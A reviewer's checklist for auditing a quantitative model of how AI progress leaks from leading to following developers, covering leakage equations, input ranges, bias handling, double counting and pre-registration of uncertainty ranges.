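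### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can check the following points without rerunning the model.

1. The analyst gives the equation that contains the leakage parameter, with its units and the direction in which progress leaks.
2. For each measurement, the analyst explains what counted as a match, which costs or dates went in, and what happened to results that nobody had copied.
3. The conversion fits the equation. A model in which results leak doesn't use β = 1 − k.
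4. Every input that the data didn't supply, such as the follower's independent speed or its cost of working alone, has its own range and a reason for it.
5. The range separates measurement error from variation between cases, and the analyst explains which of them the model needs.
6. Known biases move the range in the right direction instead of widening it equally on both sides.
7. The analyst averaged the model's results rather than its inputs, and also reports the extremes.
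8. The inputs varied together, and combinations that contradict the measured lag were not among them.
9. Theft, distillation and computing power each enter the model only once.
10. The analyst gives the value at which the main conclusion changes, in the units of the original measurement, such as a cost ratio of 0.25 or a lag of six months.
11. The analyst chose the ranges before seeing the results, or explains any later change. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may adjust the uncertainty in their inputs until the output looks acceptable.
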